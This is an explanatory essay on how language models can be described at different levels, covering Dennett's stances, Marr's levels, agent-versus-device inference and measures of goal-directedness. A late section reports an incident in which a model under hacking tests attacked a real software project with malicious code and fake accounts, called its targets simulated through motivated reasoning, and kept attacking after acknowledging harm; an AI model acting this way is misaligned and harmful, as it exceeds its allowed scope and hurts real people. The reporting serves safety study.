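# Stances, Marr's levels and levels of mechanism: three kinds of explanatory pluralism

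## Why one system can have several explanations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People disagree about what sort of thing a language model is. Some call it a next-token predictor, others a stochastic parrot, a simulator or an agent. The choice matters in practice because, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, the right way to make an AI assistant useful and safe depends on whether developers are dealing with an inflexible program, an alien or something like a digital human.

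The dispute has also appeared in the press. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word and understand nothing. Early in 2026, Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that this describes only the first stage of training, and that current assistants carry out long tasks on their own. A reader objected in a comment that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the predictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander then attributed the disagreement to "a confusion of levels".

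### What a language model is

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network takes a sequence of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate, much simpler program, the sampler, then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and passes the longer sequence back to the network. This repeats until the text is complete.

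The sampler's rule is called the decoding policy. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing what the network has learned with the output a particular policy produces from it. If the network gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.3, a greedy policy, which always picks the most likely token, produces "tea" every time. A policy that samples in proportion to the probabilities produces "coffee" in about three runs in ten.

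The network acquires its probabilities in training. In the first phase, pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and compare its output at each position with the token that came next. If the network gave that token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 (with natural logarithms) and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to lower the average penalty. The accuracy of next-token predictions is therefore the network's training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve.

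Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small, old base model, it treated the words as the start of a sentence and continued with invented history about a president who resigned. Larger base models do far better. Marks and colleagues note that to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 accurately, a network needs some procedure for multiplication. To continue a story in which two former colleagues want the same job, it needs to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

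Developers then train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". They reinforce helpful and accurate answers and discourage harmful ones. The resulting text expresses a persona, in this case the character of a helpful assistant. Lin adds that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter.

In a finished product, software around the network and its sampler supplies instructions and documents, treats some outputs as commands to other programs, and feeds the results back in as new input. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each call to the network still consisted of next-token prediction. "Language model" can refer to the network alone, the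 network with its sampler, or, loosely, the whole product, and a statement true of one may be false of another.

### Four descriptions and a way to reconcile them

Some people describe a language model as a next-token predictor, meaning that it computes which token is likely to come next. Others call it a stochastic parrot because, in their view, it stitches together forms of language according to their probability, without reference to meaning. Some describe it as a simulator that has learned to imitate the processes that produce text, and so can play many characters, including the assistant. Others describe it as an agent that prefers some future states to others, reasons about the consequences of actions and acts to bring about the states it prefers.

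People often use the first two labels interchangeably, but they make different claims. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) notes that real parrots mimic sounds and do not predict words. A word predictor would count as a parrot only if predicting words entailed insensitivity to meaning, which needs a separate argument. The meanings of the labels have also drifted. According to Lin, "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text, and the claim about meaning was one part of it. *Predictive Minds* (2023) reports a stronger version of that claim, that the text language models produce is not grounded in any intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's mind.

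The agent label has weaker and stronger forms too. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims only that the models of its day could simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts. In those contexts, they had beliefs and goals in the same sense that a robot's planning software does. Someone can accept this weaker claim and still reject the idea that a chatbot has a will of its own.

Much of the heated disagreement comes from the word "just". Someone who says that a language model is just a next-token predictor has already skipped a more basic description. The network only does arithmetic, so it could equally be called just a number cruncher. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* makes this point. Most people find "number cruncher" unhelpful because it leaves out what the arithmetic accomplishes. But anyone who prefers "predictor" for that reason still needs a reason not to move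 to an even higher-level description.

These ideas suggest a reconciling argument. According to this argument, "predictor", "parrot", "simulator" and "agent" describe language models at different levels, and descriptions at different levels do not conflict, so all four can be true of the same model.

### Explanatory pluralism

The reconciling argument owes its appeal to explanatory pluralism, a respectable position in the philosophy of science which holds that one thing can have several good explanations, none of which replaces the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that people look for different explanations depending on the question they ask, and their questions vary with their interests. For example, poor people tend to have worse health than rich people. Social epidemiologists explain this by factors such as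 work, housing and income, while molecular epidemiologists trace what happens in the cells of the people who fall ill. A city could not use even a complete molecular account to decide which housing to repair, nor could a chemist learn from a housing survey which reaction to block.

Philosophers often compare different explanations of one system to maps. A road map and a geological map of the same valley leave out different things because they serve different uses, but each can be accurate or inaccurate, and people can find out which by using it.

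Having several explanations that can all be true differs from the ordinary situation in which scientists have several hypotheses and do not yet know which is right. One doctor may suspect a virus and another a bacterium as the cause of the same fever, so a sensible hospital tests for both. The results will usually rule out at least one. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell calls the first situation "compatible" pluralism and the second "competitive" pluralism. Supporters of competitive pluralism keep several hypotheses only while they do not know which is right, and they expect one to win.

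The fact that several explanations are in use does not show which of the two arrangements holds. Scientists sometimes use several idealized models of one phenomenon that make conflicting assumptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a harder case than a set of models that each cover different features. Some pluralists think such conflicts are permanent because the world is complex or disorderly, while others attribute them to researchers' differing interests. Either way, one model's success does not show that another is correct. Predictor, simulator and agent have all proved useful descriptions of language models, but their usefulness does not settle whether they are related as the two epidemiologies are or as the two diagnoses are.

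Explanatory pluralism can also sound like relativism. An epistemic relativist holds that a belief is justified only relative to some system of standards, that there are or could be several such systems, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank them. Pluralists commonly answer that, unlike relativists, they can reject bad theories, and several give creationism as an example. Veigl (2020), in *Notes on a complicated relationship*, argues that this answer fails. A relativist can also reject creationism by the standards of her own system, and gives up only the claim to judge from a neutral standpoint. Listing the values that a good theory must have, such as accuracy or simplicity, does not help the pluralist either, because people disagree about the list. Veigl concludes that pluralism does not entail relativism, though some versions of the two are compatible.

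Explanatory pluralism is a thesis about how many good explanations a thing has, whereas relativism is about the standards by which people judge claims. The two groups of epidemiologists can share all their standards of evidence, and each can accept the other's findings as simply true. The reconciling argument needs this kind of pluralism, because it would settle very little if "agent" and "parrot" were each true relative to the standards of the people who like that word.

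### What "level" can mean

The word "level" has several meanings in everyday speech. A major is at a higher level than a corporal because majors give orders to corporals. Porcupines are at a higher level than oxygen atoms because they are larger. An engine is at a higher level than its pistons because the pistons are parts of it.

These orderings can rank the parts of one animal differently. A sauropod, a huge long-necked dinosaur, had a tiny brain. The brain controlled the legs, so it ranked above them in an ordering by control, but it ranked far below them in an ordering by size. In an ordering of parts and wholes, it ranked below the sauropod but neither above nor below the legs, since neither was part of the other. The question of what level the brain was at therefore has no definite answer unless one specifies the ordering.

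In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher Carl Craver proposes three questions for any talk of levels. The relata question is what kinds of item are sorted into levels. The relations question is what puts two items at different levels, one higher and one lower. The placement question is what puts two items at the same level. The answers for the everyday cases are as follows.

| Use of "level" | What items does it rank? | What makes one higher? | What puts two on the same level? |
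|---|---|---|---|
| Army ranks | Soldiers, or their ranks | Authority to command | Equal rank |
| Size | Objects | Being larger | Falling in the same range of size |
| School years | Pupils | Being further through the school | Being in the same year |
| Parts of a machine | The machine and its parts | Having the other as a part | No general answer |

The placement question, which asks what puts two things on the same level, has no general answer for parts of a machine. Parthood only rules out putting a thing on the same level as one of its parts. It allows a piston and a porcupine to share a level, but we learn nothing from that. Two corporals in different regiments, by contrast, are on the same level because they share a rank. An inference that is sound for one kind of level can therefore fail for another, and Craver warns that the danger is greatest when the change of meaning is easy to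 miss. He considers the word "level" too basic to how people organize the world to give up, but he wants them to say which use they intend.

In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook compare four accounts of levels from cognitive science and find that some rank things in the world while others rank descriptions or theories of those things. The computer scientist Allen Newell took his levels to be features of nature, made up of components that combine into larger and slower ones. Kersten, West and Brook read the vision scientist David Marr's levels as divisions of an investigation instead. Writers who disagree about language models differ similarly over what levels are. Astral Codex Ten describes levels of optimization, in which a company pursuing profit sets up a learning procedure that in turn shapes the network. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* refers to higher-level styles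 of description.

Most serious uses of the phrase "at different levels" for minds and computers draw on three schemes, and Craver's questions are the right ones to ask about each. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished physical, design and intentional stances, which are strategies for predicting what a system will do. Marr distinguished three kinds of question about one computation: what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical form it takes. Levels of mechanism, which Craver defends, relate the activity of a whole to the activities of its working parts.

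## Physical, design and intentional stances: strategies for prediction

Dennett's three strategies for prediction differ in what the predictor assumes about the system. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained them with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

### The chess computer

From the physical stance, the player predicts the move from the computer's actual physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to follow the electrical energy from her keystrokes through every circuit until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thought this possible in principle but hopeless in practice, because a computer has far too many relevant physical variables. The physical stance assumes nothing about what the machine is for, so only the player's own mistakes can spoil the prediction. She may have measured the state wrongly, misjudged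 a law or slipped in the calculation. (A computer with a built-in source of quantum randomness would be an exception, because its state would fix only the probabilities of its moves.)

From the design stance, she assumes that the computer and its parts will work as designed. If she has a copy of the program, she can work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing anything about the machine's materials. Her prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. People take the design stance towards most everyday devices, as when they expect a match to light, and sometimes towards living things. Dennett gives the example of expecting heavy pruning to make a plant's foliage denser.

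From the intentional stance, the player ascribes information and goals to the chess computer and assumes that it acts rationally on them. The information includes the positions of the pieces and perhaps her own known weaknesses, and the main goal is checkmate. She then works out the best move given that information and goal. This assumes that the computer will work as designed and that the design is good, so the prediction fails if the machine malfunctions or the program plays badly. It may also fail because she ascribed the wrong information or goals, because the position has no single best move, or because the computer is better than she is at finding the best move. Chess programs now beat the best human players, so she can be much surer that the program will win than of any particular move it will make.

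The three stances can give different predictions in the same chess position. Suppose the player leaves her queen where the computer's bishop can take it, but the capture would let her force checkmate four moves later. From the intentional stance, she can predict that the computer will leave the queen alone, because a rational opponent would. But if she knows that the program searches only two moves ahead and scores positions higher when it has more pieces, she can predict from the design stance that it will take the queen. If she then sees smoke coming from the power supply, she can predict from the physical stance that it will not move at all.

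### Relative to a predictor

Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He adds that this status is relative to how a particular person tries to predict the system. The chess computer is an intentional system for an opponent who has no better way to anticipate its moves. The definition does not settle whether the computer "really" has beliefs. A player who prefers to speak of its "information store" and "goal specifications" will do the same calculation and reach the same prediction.

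The choice of stance is therefore practical, and Dennett holds that people can switch between stances without inconsistency. One person might play against the computer from the intentional stance, improve its program from the design stance and repair it from the physical stance. Her assumptions in one role do not contradict those in another, because she makes each for the purpose of a prediction. The predictions can still conflict, as they do over the queen, and then at most one comes true.

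A stance is also different from a level of detail. Someone predicting a computer's behavior from the design stance can treat its smallest working parts as strategy generators and consequence testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. Moving from strategy generators to transistors gives her a much more detailed description, but she is still taking the design stance because she assumes that each transistor will do its job. She takes the physical stance only when she drops that assumption and asks what this piece of silicon will do in its present condition. People who pair the stances with Marr's three levels often overlook this difference.

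Dennett recommends the intentional stance when there is reason to think a system is well designed and the other stances are impractical. He imagines travellers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection has shaped the creatures, the travellers can expect them to respond to common dangers and opportunities in ways that usually help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can then work out what the creatures need, ascribe suitable beliefs and desires to them, and predict what they will do. Similarly, people can predict which way a mouse will go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without having studied how mice behave in mazes.

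### Two design stances

The stances seem to form a series in which each adds an assumption to the one before and makes prediction easier. When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, we fall back on the design stance, and when that fails too, on the physical stance. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that this series depends on an ambiguity in the design stance.

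Dennett sometimes uses "design" to mean only that a system has a purpose and that its parts have functions that serve it. The maker's intentions are then irrelevant, so someone who uses an old iron as a doorstop can still predict that it will hold the door. At other times he explains function through a designer's reasons, as when he describes reverse engineering as working out why the original engineers built a device as they did. For living things, he treats "Mother Nature" as the designer.

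Vermaas and colleagues propose replacing the design stance with two stances. In the teleological design stance, the predictor assigns an object's purpose and functions herself. In the intentional designer stance, she assumes that another agent assigned them and takes the intentional stance towards that agent. Engineers use both. They normally describe a buzzer by what its designers meant it to do, but an investigator may say that a light switch "functioned as a detonator" when its spark set off a gas explosion, without supposing that anyone designed it for that.

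The two approaches can give different answers about the same object. Some ancient Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have worked as electric batteries. Someone who asks only what the parts would be good for may conclude that the vessels were meant to make electricity. Someone who considers what the makers believed may conclude that the vessels held sacred scrolls, which the metals were meant to protect from divine terror.

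With this change, ranking the stances by how much they assume gives a series of four: the physical stance, the teleological design stance, the intentional stance and the intentional designer stance, which assumes both a purpose and a rational designer. The design stance therefore ranks below the intentional stance on the teleological reading and above it on the designer reading. There is also no longer a single order in which to switch stances when a prediction fails. Vermaas and colleagues give the example of shopping software that asks a European customer which state she lives in. A rational agent dealing with a European would have little reason to ask this, but the question is easy to explain if we suppose that the designer was thinking of American addresses. The customer has then moved from the intentional stance to the intentional designer stance without passing through either of the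 others.

### A network without a written design

A language model fits neither version of the design stance neatly. Its developers write the architecture, which determines how the parts of the network connect, and choose the training procedure and objective. But they do not write the weights or decide in advance what job any group of weights will do.

The intentional designer stance still works for behaviour that the developers aimed at. If they trained an assistant to refuse requests for help with making weapons, a user can reasonably predict that it will refuse. She learns nothing from this about the network's internal parts, which the developers did not plan. A researcher who studies those parts has to use the teleological design stance. She might find a group of units that makes a name more likely to appear if it occurred earlier in the text, give the group the function of copying names,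 and predict that the network will copy names less often when she switches the group off. The function she assigns is a hypothesis, whereas an engineer with a wiring diagram can look up a part's function.

Training resembles selection in some ways. Vermaas and colleagues discuss a person who selects a pebble to use as a paperweight. She has not designed it or given its parts any functions, so neither design stance describes her role, and they consider adding an "intentional selector stance" for such cases. Unlike the pebble, a network changes extensively during training. But the changes depend only on whether they improve the training objective, and nobody needs to know how they do so.

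This gives a predictor some reason to assume good design, as natural selection did on Dennett's distant planet. A well-trained network should predict text well if the text resembles its training text. But the assumption has limits. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) points out that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do best to treat every similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. Likewise, training favours whatever reduces the average penalty, so a network may score well by using a shortcut that works on its training text but fails elsewhere.

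The lack of a written design also makes it hard to say what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a language model gives 9,616 as the product of 347 and 28, when the right answer is 9,716. The chips may have carried out every operation correctly, in which case the hardware has not malfunctioned, but the model has still failed to do what its developers wanted. Whether part of the network has malfunctioned depends on whether it has a part whose function is to multiply. Perhaps it has only a part that estimates products roughly, and that part worked as it should. The player could compare the chess program's behaviour with its instructions, but she has no instructions for the language model, so she may be unable to tell a broken part from one whose function she has misunderstood.

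### Does the intentional stance find anything real?

If anything counts as an intentional system when it is useful to treat it as one, beliefs and desires may seem to be only convenient fictions. Dennett's early work encouraged this reading. In one of his examples, which Stich discusses, two robots behave just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally runs a quite different program. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs, so ascribing a belief implies almost nothing about what happens inside the believer. Dennett saw this as an advantage, because it meant that no discovery in brain science could show that people have no beliefs.

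Stich replies that this protects beliefs by changing what "belief" means. He borrows Dennett's case of apparent people who turn out to be organic puppets that Martians control remotely. Dennett agreed that such a discovery would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. But we could predict the puppets' behaviour from the intentional stance as well as before, so by Dennett's definition they would still be intentional systems. Stich concludes that the ordinary concept of belief includes some requirement about what causes the behaviour.

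Stich's other main objection is to the intentional stance's assumption that a system believes what it ought to believe and draws the conclusions that follow. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, most people suppose that he is not yet good at sums, not that he has strange beliefs about coins or is trying to cheat. People can easily describe such mistakes in everyday talk about belief, but a theory of ideally rational systems has no room for them. Stich considers whether Dennett could allow a range of imperfect intentional systems, each with its own flaws. He thinks this is better but still objectionable, because it measures every believer against an ideal that nobody knows how to specify. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty. Stich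 himself thinks that people use themselves as the standard, and so find familiar mistakes easy to describe and bizarre ones hard.

Dennett answered the lemonade case in "Making Sense of Ourselves". He accepted that people notice and explain such errors, but argued that there is often no precise answer to what the boy believes when he makes one. On this view, descriptions of belief become vague exactly where rationality breaks down, and to say more, one needs to know how the boy does his sums.

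As Vermaas and colleagues report, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987 that Dennett treats rationality in two incompatible ways. His official view is that rationality is something a predictor ascribes, but he often writes as if organisms were rational whether or not anyone tried to predict them. She found a similar problem in the design stance, which relies on the idea of malfunction. She argued that an artefact's malfunction depends on what its designers or users intended. If malfunction in organisms also depends on intentions, the design stance collapses into the intentional stance, and natural selection can no longer supply designs without a designer. If malfunction is independent of anyone's intentions, the design stance tends to collapse into the physical stance.

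Dennett's best-known defence of the reality of beliefs is his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". It includes several pictures made by the same simple procedure, which draws a row of black and white bars and changes some of the dots at random. The bars are obvious in some pictures and have disappeared in the noisiest one. Dennett proposed that a pattern is really present if the picture can be described more briefly than by listing every dot, even if the description has to include a list of exceptions.

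Listing 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred departs from the bars, the most efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions, plus a few to describe the bars. With one dot in ten changed, the exceptions take about 422 bits, and with one in four about 730. If each dot has an even chance of being changed, the exceptions take the full 900 bits and describing the bars saves nothing. A pattern can therefore be real despite noise, until the noise erases it completely.

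Dennett held that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. Such a pattern shortens the description of behaviour whatever people's interests are, though their interests affect whether they use it. This answers Baker's complaint about rationality fairly well, because behaviour can be compressible in this way before anyone has tried to predict it. It answers her complaint about malfunction less well, because the bars show which dots are exceptions but not that an exception is a fault. The idea of a fault still depends on a purpose, which the pattern does not supply.

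Dennett accepted that the reply also allows two people to describe the same behaviour with different patterns, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. If both descriptions are shorter than a full record of the behaviour, there may be no further fact that makes one of them correct. The essay also leaves the Martian objection unresolved, because the puppets' behaviour contains a real pattern, but the pattern seems to belong to the Martians. Compressible behaviour is good evidence that there is something to explain, but it can leave open which thing has the beliefs.

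### Comparing agents with devices

Dennett's test is whether a shorter description exists. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn a similar idea into a calculation of how strongly a particular piece of behaviour supports an intentional description. They describe a "device" directly by the output it gives for each input, and an "agent" by a goal, assuming that it usually chooses an action that best serves that goal. Their calculation does not include the design stance.

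Many different devices and many different agents could have produced the same behaviour. The method therefore averages over the possible devices to obtain D, the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device, and over the possible goals to obtain A, the corresponding probability if it is an agent. If both kinds are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

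Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move.

To see how the numbers arise, suppose the triangle is already facing right in a corridor. It moves right four times, meets a wall, turns and moves up four times, and reaches the red balloon. The other balloons are behind it, so each move was the single best one for reaching red.

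- For the agent, the method does not know in advance how often the triangle makes mistakes, and treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the probability of eight best moves in a row is 1/9. The chance that red was the goal is 1/4, so A is about 1/36. The other three goals add almost nothing.
- For the device, the method learns a separate habit for each situation. In a new situation, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move again, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The four moves to the right have a joint probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7, or 1/35. The turn at the wall has a probability of 1/4, and the next two moves up have a joint probability of 1/4 × 2/5, or 1/10. Before the last move the triangle has the balloon in front of it, which is another new situation, so that move has a probability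 of 1/4. D is therefore 1/5,600.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.99. Most of the difference arises at the corner and after it, where the device needs a separate habit for each of three new situations, while the agent keeps the same goal.

The published experiments use longer paths. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means the hypothesis predicted the path better.

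| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by a little |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path to the blue balloon is relevant to Stich's complaint about irrationality. The triangle wasted many steps on the way to this balloon, which was hard to reach, but a goal with a fairly high error rate still predicted the path better than any set of habits.

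In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the 64.49 for describing it as a device (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, its score improved to 30.30. An intentional description can always be made to fit by adding a change of mind, but in this method each change lowers the probability a little, so there would be no advantage in describing a system that seemed to change its mind at every step as an agent.

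The result depends on the observer as well as the system. An observer who already expected devices that follow corridors would give the path to the red balloon a higher probability under the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective, which agrees with Dennett's claim that a thing is an intentional system relative to a predictor. They also apply the idea informally to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Its policy network maps a board position to a move, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is a very short description.

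A probability of 0.99 for "agent" means that the triangle's behaviour is very probably simpler to predict by treating it as an agent than by treating it as a mechanism. It does not mean a 1 per cent chance that the triangle has no goal and a 99 per cent chance that it has no mechanism, because, as Orseau and colleagues say, every physical system can be described in either way. The AlphaGo network, for example, maps boards to moves whichever description predicts its behaviour better.

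### Goal-directedness in language models

The intentional stance predicts that a system will use what it can do to get what it wants. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates it from success, because a weak model that tries its best can be fully goal-directed and still fail. Their measure is:

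goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A value of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent per measurement. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the towers would be if the model estimated heights just as well during the building task. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's simulated towers averaged 17 centimetres, 2 more than random, and its real towers averaged 16.4, 1.4 more than random, its goal-directedness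 would be 1.4 / 2, or 0.7.

In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the software randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then used the numbers it had. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure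 captures a fairly stable feature of each model.

The ranking did not simply follow ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models tested were available in early 2025 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their scores are little guide to current systems, but the same method can be used on newer models without change.

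A low score may mean that the model pursues its goal half-heartedly, or that it has another goal as well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Dennett noticed the same choice in 1971. When someone acts unexpectedly, people first revise the information or goals they ascribe to him, and only later question his rationality. The block tasks measure pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so they cannot show which interpretation is right. For a practical prediction, it may be enough to know that these models measure too little when measuring is only one step in a larger task. This rule about how the models work predicts a mistake that we would miss if we assumed they were rational.

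### When a model's answers do not predict its actions

People usually find out what someone believes by asking. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether this works for a language model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

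In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people use. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During the run, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise.

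If the model acted on that belief, the intentional stance offers an easy explanation, that it attacked because it wanted the data and thought no real person would suffer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident in simulation. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

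The model's answers changed as they should. After about four additions on average, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction therefore greatly reduced the attacks, while the facts about the maintainer had no detectable effect on the model's actions.

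Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 did not. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

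A separate experiment placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour occurred outside this situation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or fewer. Some of the newer models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so their low figures may not predict their behaviour elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

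These results rule out a simple way of using the intentional stance, though they do not defeat it. A predictor who took Mythos 5's answers as its beliefs, and assumed that it wanted to avoid harming people, would have predicted that it would stop. She could revise the goals and suppose that finishing the task mattered more to it than avoiding harm, or revise the beliefs and suppose that it treated the maintainer as simulated while working, whatever it said when questioned. Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for the second revision in its reasoning, which often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI system from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion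 that would allow the attack to continue, which the researchers describe as a form of motivated reasoning.

They also suggest that the training that taught Mythos 5 to avoid harm may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its conduct on long, difficult tasks. A predictor who accepts this would stop looking for one set of beliefs and goals behind both, and would expect cautious answers to direct questions and reckless actions on long tasks. The replays do not favour any one of these explanations. The investigators had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, and their evidence about its beliefs came from its own answers and written reasoning, which they could not check independently.

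## Marr's levels: three questions about one computation

A stance helps someone predict what a system will do, whereas Marr wanted to understand how anything that processes information does its job. He argued that this requires answering three questions, one at each level. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its procedure, and the implementation level covers its physical form.

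Marr worked out the scheme with Tomaso Poggio, who later recalled that they began with three levels from his earlier work on the fly's visual system: cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A complete record of how a fly turns in flight would not show what problem its visual system solves. In *Vision* (1982), Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the structure of a feather makes sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics.

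### The cash register

Marr's main example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Addition maps two numbers to a third, and it has the same properties whether people write the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals.

The computational level also covers why the register adds prices instead of, say, multiplying them. Marr's answer is that shoppers expect a bill to obey certain rules:

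- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as buying the item.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication breaks the first rule, because a £5 item bought along with nothing would cost 5 × 0, or £0.

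Addition on a clock face also obeys these four rules, so Marr was not quite right that they define addition. A register that went back to zero at 113 pence would satisfy all four, but a shopper with 112 pence worth of goods could add a one-penny sweet and pay nothing. For prices in whole pence, a fifth rule fixes this by requiring that a one-penny item raise any total by one penny. Marr's argument still holds, because the facts about shopping still show which function a register ought to compute.

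At the algorithmic level, the designer chooses a way to represent the numbers and a procedure for combining them. Cash registers usually represent prices in decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. Each representation makes some information easy to find and other information hard to find. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. It is easy to spot a power of ten in decimal and a power of two in binary, but multiplying in Roman numerals is very awkward.

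At the implementation level, the same carrying procedure can run in transistors or in a child doing homework. Marr also mentions a machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. The machine plays noughts and crosses using a standard procedure that cannot lose.

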